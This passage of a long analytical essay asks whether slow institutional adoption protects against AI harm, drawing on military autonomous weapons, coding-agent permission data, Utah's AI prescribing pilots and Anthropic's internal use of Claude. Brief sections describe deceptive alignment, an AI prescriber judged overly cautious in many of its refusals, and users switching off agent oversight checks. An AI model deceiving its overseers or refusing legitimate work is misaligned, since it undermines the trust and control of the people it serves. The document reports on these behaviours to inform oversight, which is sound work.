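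Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy for much of the shortfall. Officials have an interest in blaming the process instead of their own choices, and American factories could not have built cheap drones in large numbers anyway. Even so, procurement rules slowed Replicator without making it safer, and they did not block the Switchblade.

### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as the main example, and asks which of them a major war would remove.

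| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a major war | Steckler's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small onboard computers run weaker recognition software | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain | Fund research |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Gives way once the consequences are clear | Reward experiments and honest feedback |
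| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed the Switchblade | Speed up | Simplify, but keep minimum standards |
| Political obstacles | Congress has stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Among the first to fall | Maintain steady support and funding |
| Industrial challenges | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but some parts stay scarce | Invest at home and work with allies |
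| Testing and evaluation | Fire Scout needed six years after its first flight | Speeds up, with a minimum standard of safety | Expand and modernise |
| Integration | Replicator's drones arrived without doctrine | Stays difficult | Train specialists who serve in units |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Could weaken if fighting became much larger and faster | Keep human authority and accountability |

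Most importantly, the last column shows that Steckler wants to reduce the barriers that come from culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry and integration, but keep testing, human oversight and some basic standards for what the Pentagon buys. Cheap drones with narrow abilities may need only field trials by their users. More capable machines need close scrutiny, including by specialists who try to fool their sensors and corrupt their training data.

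Steckler argues for testing mainly because it helps adoption. If the Pentagon fields unready equipment, troops will either refuse to use it or face more danger when they do. The Shadow is an example of the first outcome, and the M-16 of the second. Patriot complicates the argument because crews trusted the system more than it deserved. Troops may readily use a poorly tested weapon and discover its faults only in an accident.

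Steckler accepts full autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as stopping a missile aimed at a city, but not for weighing the risk to civilians. Defense is often hard to separate from attack. For example, a Ukrainian unit that attacks to push back Russian troops is doing both.

Steckler would keep mostly designed safeguards and reduce most of the accidental ones. This is sensible if the designed safeguards are strong, but if they are weak, a slow bureaucracy may be one of the few things keeping an unready weapon from reaching the troops. The order in which the Pentagon removes barriers therefore matters.

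### What the Pentagon loosened

In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its operational test office to cut nearly 74 percent of its staff and 80 percent of its budget. The office approves the services' test plans and reports the results to Congress, but the services run most of the trials themselves. Testing therefore continued, with a much weaker independent check on it. Two former directors of the office warned that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

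The Pentagon abolished JCIDS the same summer. Few people defended the process, which was notoriously slow, but manufacturers and buyers had used it to learn what the military needed. Steckler worries that without minimum standards, officials will not know what to buy and may skip checks such as reviewing technical data. The Pentagon also gave new executives control of whole groups of weapons, which should prevent the split that hampered Replicator. But each executive's office must now handle work that several teams used to share, and the Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian staff in 2025.

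In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to make the military an "'AI-first' warfighting force". On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden years, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). But it also requires that AI be reliable and controllable and that commanders remain personally accountable, according to Small Wars Journal.

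In October a GAO report found that the Pentagon's AI projects, some of them weapons, did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Written guidelines are a weak replacement for an office that checks whether people follow them.

In November, Hegseth also told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use weapons against drones as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A record like this might have helped the soldiers who were waiting for mine-resistant vehicles, but it also makes caution riskier for an official's career, whether or not the caution is justified.

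### A command for autonomous weapons

The largest change is still a plan. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Its purpose is to speed up a buying system that can't keep pace with technology, according to Oliverio (2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The idea had support in Congress, where a Senate committee had already proposed a robotics command under a four-star general in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

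The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that a new combatant command needs legislation. But the project's leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

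The plan includes new careers in robotics, which should reduce the resistance that comes from professional identity. The Air Force's drone crews had suffered for years because flying drones did not advance their careers. But officers in the new command would have a career reason to trust drones, just as fighter pilots had one to doubt them. Their judgment that an autonomous weapon was safe would therefore be weaker evidence than a verdict from an independent test office.

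### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive aims to reduce failures that could lead a weapon to attack unintended targets, and it requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out. Weapons above a certain level of autonomy need an extra review by senior officials.

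In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through this review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). One possible explanation is that nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous enough to need it. Another is that some Pentagon leaders, as Lawfare reports, misread the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. If that discouraged them from proposing such weapons, the directive was a deliberate safeguard that worked partly by accident, because its confusing wording stopped projects that the review might have approved.

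The 2023 revision was meant to clear up this confusion. That August, a Pentagon official said the review process had started but the details were classified. The public therefore can't tell how many weapons have gone through it or whether any have been rejected.

Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive again. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the Pentagon shortened testing or limited human judgement. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

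The Pentagon appears to have missed the deadline. No revised directive was public by early December 2026, though the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it. If it did not, the 2023 version remains in force, and bureaucratic delay has for now preserved a safeguard that the president wanted to rewrite.

### What Congress did

Congress has so far mainly asked for information. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 includes a section on notifying Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*.

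The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the next act, finished on 10 June 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions. People would have to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would also write the directive's review into law, so that a defence secretary could not simply abolish it.

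The database of near misses could be especially valuable, because Hawley had found the same kinds of error recurring in Patriot tests for years, and a shared record would make such patterns harder to ignore. The draft also makes the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. If Congress passed the rules without restoring the funding, the office would have to do more checks with fewer people.

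The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It does not specify how much human judgement is enough, and it leaves out a proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

Nobody yet knows which of these rules will become law. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong ones. The watchdog group POGO said the bill was nearly done, but *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026) reported that Congress was still weighing changes on 3 December.

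### The dispute with Anthropic

One supplier, Anthropic, let the Pentagon use its Claude models and said it was willing to adapt its rules for the military, but refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted "full, unrestricted access". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

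The Pentagon argues that commanders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Commanders also have a practical reason to dislike a supplier's restrictions, which could interfere with an operation. Trump's June memorandum accordingly calls for contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval.

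Anthropic could answer that a lawful use may still be unsafe if the model makes too many mistakes, and that Anthropic knows a good deal about the model's weaknesses because it built the model. But Anthropic cannot see most of what the military knows about a mission, and voters did not choose its executives. The case for letting a company limit military use of its model is strongest where Congress has not done so.

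In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic for refusing to remove its safeguards. It also adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The June memorandum ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

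Anthropic's refusal was a deliberate safeguard, and it has probably had little effect on autonomous weapons so far. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in such a weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also weakened the refusal by signing Pentagon contracts without the limits Anthropic had demanded, which led to criticism and resignations at both companies. A single supplier that withdraws can delay a use of AI only until the military finds another supplier.

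In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon. The project continued without Google, and in 2025 the company dropped its ban on AI for weapons.

### Targeting in the Iran war

Maven became the most important military use of AI in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The software, which Palantir now supplies, helps staff find and process targets, and people approve the strikes. Computer vision and Claude had together raised the number of targets staff could process to 5,000 a day.

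American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If the figure of 5,000 is right, staff could process roughly 15 times as many targets as the military struck, so finding targets no longer limited the bombing. Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. The military has not said how many people checked the targets, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one.

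Steckler argues that the speed did not bring strategic success, and compares the number of targets to the number of bombs dropped on Vietnam. The number of targets per day measures activity and is poor evidence of how many were correct or worth attacking.

In the first days of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to Steckler, it killed more than 175 children and teachers. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that about 120 of the dead were children. According to NOTUS, the United States struck the school by mistake because it was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation but had not released its findings by 26 November.

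The role of AI in the strike is unknown. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blame the old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). These statements can all be true, because software can work as designed and still pass on a wrong label, and staff who process hundreds of targets a day have less time to notice the error.

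It is also unclear whether a slower process would have saved the school. Staff working by hand from the same outdated data could have made the same mistake. But a slower campaign would have given them more time to compare the label with recent images, and might have reached that target later or not at all. The investigators could help settle this by publishing when someone last checked the target and who approved it.

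Whatever they find, the rules for autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons that select and attack targets, while Maven recommends targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that chooses targets as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon would then have to test how often the software is wrong, as well as whether the missile hits where it was aimed.

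Governments still describe safety mostly as keeping a person involved. The defence official told NOTUS that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which is more than the directive requires. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. Even a binding version of that agreement would probably have allowed the Minab strike, because a person approves each target in the American system.

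## Organisations that use AI agents

The American armed forces are under orders to adopt AI quickly, but most companies, hospitals and public agencies can adopt it more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for relying on slow adoption. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades, which would give people time to keep it under control.

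### Why slow adoption might protect people

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption and diffusion follow. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in a laboratory does not bring an equally sudden change outside it. Electricity, for example, hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work.

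Software can reach everyone at once, but people need time to change their habits. According to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. In earlier research, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They attribute the lag largely to safety, because testers find it hard to anticipate how complex models will fail.

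Their main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, found it accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In old records, the tool could therefore "predict" an illness that a doctor had already spotted, but it lacked that clue for a new patient whose doctor had not yet noticed anything.

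The example is a good argument for caution, but it weakens the claim that high-stakes fields adopt slowly. Hospitals were using Epic's tool before its fault became known, and many already ran the company's other software. A cautious institution may quickly accept a new function from a supplier it knows.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an organisation will want to see an AI system do less critical work reliably before trusting it with important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave such a system more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "not a lucky accident" but a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. If they are right, slow adoption is a less accidental safeguard than it seems.

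Success at one task is good evidence about another only if both need the same abilities. The US Army saw Patriot intercept Scuds and wrongly concluded that it could tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. An AI system might also behave well during testing and badly once it has more power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They consider deception an engineering problem, because developers can detect it by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems.

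Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that careless adopters bear most of the harm from their own accidents. This should discourage a race between countries. There was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power, because a reactor accident mainly harms the country that built the reactor. Companies can more easily shift the harm to others, as steamboat operators and meatpackers once did, until regulation makes them bear it. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped to ruin Uber's and Cruise's driverless-car businesses. But the woman killed in Tempe was a pedestrian, not an Uber customer, and her death damaged Uber's business because it was clear whose car had hit her.

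### Exceptions, revisions and critics

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as a field where this went wrong. Critics blame recommendation algorithms for many social problems, and TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely on them more heavily. Regulators acted slowly, partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms cause.

Harm from AI agents could be quick to notice and easy to trace, as with cars, or slow to notice and hard to trace, as with social media. If an agent deletes a company's customer database, the staff will probably know within hours. If it writes code with a subtle security flaw, the damage may appear a year later at another company, and people may never trace it back to the agent.

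Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual dynamics. This is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it excludes the field where competitive pressure has most overcome caution. They also concede that regulation would be harder if adoption moved faster than regulation did, though in 2025 they had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

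In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers who had moved towards their view after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing that they might have misunderstood the argument. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if it keeps improving rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. "Normal" also does not mean predictable, since AI companions and "AI psychosis" had taken most observers by surprise.

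The guide also separates the economic argument from the safety argument, and concedes that a reader may accept one and reject the other. This matters because AI could take decades to transform the economy even if a few reckless organisations did serious damage in the first years.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis can seem "almost tautological" to people who share its assumptions. A view is difficult to test if no breakthrough can weaken it. Their prediction that diffusion will stay slow in high-consequence tasks is easier to check, because it would be wrong if hospitals or banks handed such tasks to agents within a few years.

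In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that *AI as Normal Technology* moves too easily from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI is like earlier technologies. A technology could spread slowly and still end up unlike anything before it. oliviahelens also disputes the paper's predictions that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, describing them as already false or soon to be. The blogger names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Institutional resistance offers little protection against that risk, because someone who wants AI's help with a biological weapon does not need a hospital or a bank to adopt it first.

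Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies another assumption, that each round of AI progress must wait until organisations have widely deployed the last one. Some abilities, such as writing code, may develop mostly in the laboratory. Waymo's cars also became much safer with very little deployment. If AI can improve without wide use, its capabilities will keep growing while organisations hesitate to adopt it.

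### How much freedom people give agents

Software engineering is the best place to test these arguments, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million "tool calls" (single actions such as running a program or sending a message). Nearly half came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that showed signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. These figures count actions and projects, so they don't show how many organisations use agents or have formally approved them.

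The study of tool calls partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent, and only 0.8 percent looked irreversible. Actions that combined high risk with high autonomy were rare, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were tests. But Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see its customers' full systems. Worryingly, people were involved in only 67 percent of the calls on complex tasks, such as searching for unknown security flaws, compared with 87 percent on the simplest tasks.

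Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

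Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble. In weapons policy terms, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. This could improve supervision by directing attention where it is needed, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Someone watching for a useful result may overlook a dangerous action that helps to produce it. The comparison may also exaggerate how much individuals change, since people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

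Requiring approval for every action turned out to be weak protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97 percent of permission requests, but rejected 39 percent of plans when the agent presented a whole plan for review.

A high approval rate could mean that most requests were harmless, so Anthropic paid for an experiment. Partway through a coding session, a research vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 of 1,053 professional testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

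The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so programmers might be more careful with their employer's systems. Still, the decline within a session fits Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 warning that requiring a person to approve every action would either turn that person into a "rubber stamp" or lose out to something less safe.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for individuals and small teams. In this mode another AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. On those figures, the automatic check would let through more dangerous commands than the testers did only if agents attempted nearly eight times as many. That margin is large, but people will also leave agents running for longer once the approval requests stop.

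There is less evidence about actual harm. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users had mostly chosen their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in replacing a check that annoys its customers. Its evidence that people approve requests out of habit is more convincing than its evidence that auto mode is safe.

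### What the organisation approved and what its staff use

The permissions staff give an agent can differ greatly from what their organisation has formally approved. By June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking permission, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. At some point, 62 percent had switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about such commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

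Anthropic does not say how many of these people were at work, or how many employers knew. But at the software company Gusto, engineers were so tired of approval requests that they were starting to bypass the checks, until the company adopted auto mode. A company may therefore approve an agent on the understanding that a person will check each action, and end up with a far more autonomous one without deciding to.

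At a software company, the pressure to automate can come from employees, who can act on it without a budget or a change of policy. Slow procedures at the top offer little protection if employees can remove the safeguard with one click. The pattern in the Air Force was the reverse, with senior officers holding back drones while a few pilots tried to automate more.

Suppliers can also change how autonomous a product is after a customer has adopted it. Anthropic initially kept auto mode optional for its large business customers so that their administrators could review it, but planned to make it the default about a month later. Customers therefore had about a month before the change to complete a review that might once have taken a year. Administrators can set a different default or turn the mode off.

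This exposes a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages. A company does need time to adopt a new tool and reorganise its work, as they say, but it can then take on much more autonomy without repeating the slow stages. Similarly, hospitals that used Epic's records could easily add the sepsis tool.

The health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so they no longer depended on hand-compiled lists of permitted commands. This should bring official policy closer to actual practice, but a mistake in the shared setting would affect everyone. Without accident rates for early and late adopters, nobody can say whether slower companies have avoided much harm.

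### The overhang objection

Slow adoption may also cause problems later. If AI keeps improving while organisations hold back, unused capability (often called an overhang) accumulates, and organisations could start using it all at once when their resistance ends. An organisation that waits four years has to handle four years of improvement without the practice it could have gained by learning to supervise each version before the next arrived.

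Anthropic sees signs in its own data of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can work more autonomously than users let them. In January 2026 half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, while METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person hours. The longest turns are better evidence. They grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, and the growth stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models. This suggests that users were gradually letting the models do more of what they already could, which is fairly reassuring.

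AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress to find out whether sudden releases are common. It looked for cases where a ban or a war paused work on a technology while an important input, which for AI would be computer chips, kept improving. After such a pause, progress should jump back towards its old trend.

The closest match was the land speed record. It hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, first because the Second World War diverted industry and later because private buyers could not easily get the jet engines developed during the war. Then a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite return to the earlier trend and soon stopped rising again. Optical cables showed a clearer pause and recovery, but the cause was technical, since engineers needed three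 improvements to work at the same time.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that has lost its promise. Demand for the input also falls, so the input improves more slowly.

None of these reasons applies well to institutional resistance. When one hospital declines to buy an AI system, investors and engineers keep working on it because other hospitals may still want it. The fact that overhang is rare after a ban is therefore weak evidence about what follows slow adoption. The US Air Force is a closer comparison. After years of reluctance, it expanded its drone fleet faster than it could train willing crews. The New York Stock Exchange also automated in a hurry. A war set the timing for the Air Force and a rule change set it for the exchange, so neither had much chance to choose a slower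 pace.

Narayanan accepts part of the objection. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan warned that trying to keep powerful AI in few hands (nonproliferation) makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur", and advised governments to promote diffusion. So even the leading advocates of the slow-diffusion view do not want organisations to be slower than they are. In their guide, they complain that air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, at enormous cost.

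### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tried to replace open-ended resistance to AI autonomy with planned steps. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax particular state rules for a company, on conditions they both agree to. In 2026, it allowed AI systems from two companies to begin doing work that the law reserves for doctors and other licensed staff.

The pilot with Doctronic, which went live in about January, covers renewing existing prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 eligible drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with the company sets out the steps. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software compares the prescription with pharmacy records and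 asks about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and passes unusual cases to a doctor. It cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs.

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health announced a second pilot, in which AI issues first prescriptions. It is open to adults with mild to moderate acne and covers only treatments that patients apply to the skin. Severe or complex cases go to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles.

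| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, for the first 250 patients | Two doctors independently approve each prescription, for the first 100 patients |
| 2 | The company checks 10% of cases | The AI prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, up to 500 patients |
| 3 | Random checks | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

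Before Nolla can move to the next stage, its AI must agree with the doctors at least 95 percent of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve the move in writing (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*). The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. This process allows learning through use while doctors are in a position to catch early mistakes.

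The numbers of patients are small, however. If 100 patients pass through without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 percent. After 500 patients, it could be about 0.6 percent. The later reviews also miss a lot because they cover only 10 percent of patients. If the AI made a particular mistake with one patient in 500, reviewers would see about one case for every 5,000 patients, and the other cases would go undetected unless those affected noticed something wrong. This may be acceptable for acne creams, but much less so for heart medicines.

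Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results Doctronic has published from its first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When a reviewing doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate. The doctors considered 31 percent of the AI's decisions not to renew overly cautious.

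These doctors clearly weren't approving everything out of habit, the way many Claude Code users seem to. A doctor reviewing one patient's prescription answers a narrower and more familiar question than a programmer facing the fiftieth request of the day. But the doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent review. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would help patients it had wrongly turned away, but it would change the system after the doctors had tested it.

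Seven months into Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the system was still in its first stage and a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, although Fortune (2026) had announced in January that AI was prescribing there with "no doctor required". About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious harm but had no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a person trying to trick the system might exploit.

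The slow pace may cause harm. Doctronic's other founder told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. If both figures are right, that difficulty causes about 37,500 deaths a year. But the 30 percent includes people who cannot afford their medicine, whom faster renewals would not help, and the figures come from a company that sells renewals.

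Doctors resisted the Doctronic pilot over both safety and authority. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, having learned of it only after it was running. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care. The AI office refused to suspend the pilot and later set up a working group with the board. As with the Air Force's first drones, opposition from one office did not stop the project.

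Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, objects more generally to the state's approach, which he calls a "flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He thinks an AI system should meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who train for years before they receive a licence, though he does not oppose AI prescribing in principle. Utah instead tests the system on the job, on a narrow task. That makes sense for acne, where mistakes are usually minor, but it would be a poor precedent if later pilots covered riskier drugs with equally few patients.

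The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement* (2026) with Nolla also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that its AI's outputs cause. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on careless adopters paying for their accidents, and this clause makes Nolla more likely to pay for any it causes.

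## AI developers: the earliest adopters of their own systems

Cautious customers can delay the adoption of an AI agent only after someone has built it. AI developers use their own agents before a hospital or a bank can buy them, and one of the main uses is developing the next model. A cautious hospital still protects its own patients, but it can't prevent an accident while a developer is training or testing a model, and it does little to slow the models' improvement.

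### Claude's share of Anthropic's work

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, according to VibeCodeHQ's account of Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*. A widely shared post confused this share of code with a share of people, as State of AI pointed out in *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026). By September, Claude's share of the code was over 90 percent, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

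These shares are a poor measure of how much faster Anthropic works. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as engineers had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic conceded that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, according to Tokenfeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code*. In a March survey of 130 staff, the median estimate was that Claude raised their output about fourfold, but the company thought the true figure was lower. In its August risk report, Anthropic said research was significantly faster with AI but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

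Code output rose eightfold while research speed less than doubled, which suggests that writing code was not the main limit on research. Researchers also need computer chips, time for experiments to finish and good judgement about which experiments to run, and people still review Claude's code. These limits slow the company down without any institutional resistance.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's choice of next step 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.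 That estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is much less reliable than a count of merged code, but the rise is too large to dismiss as noise in the ratings.

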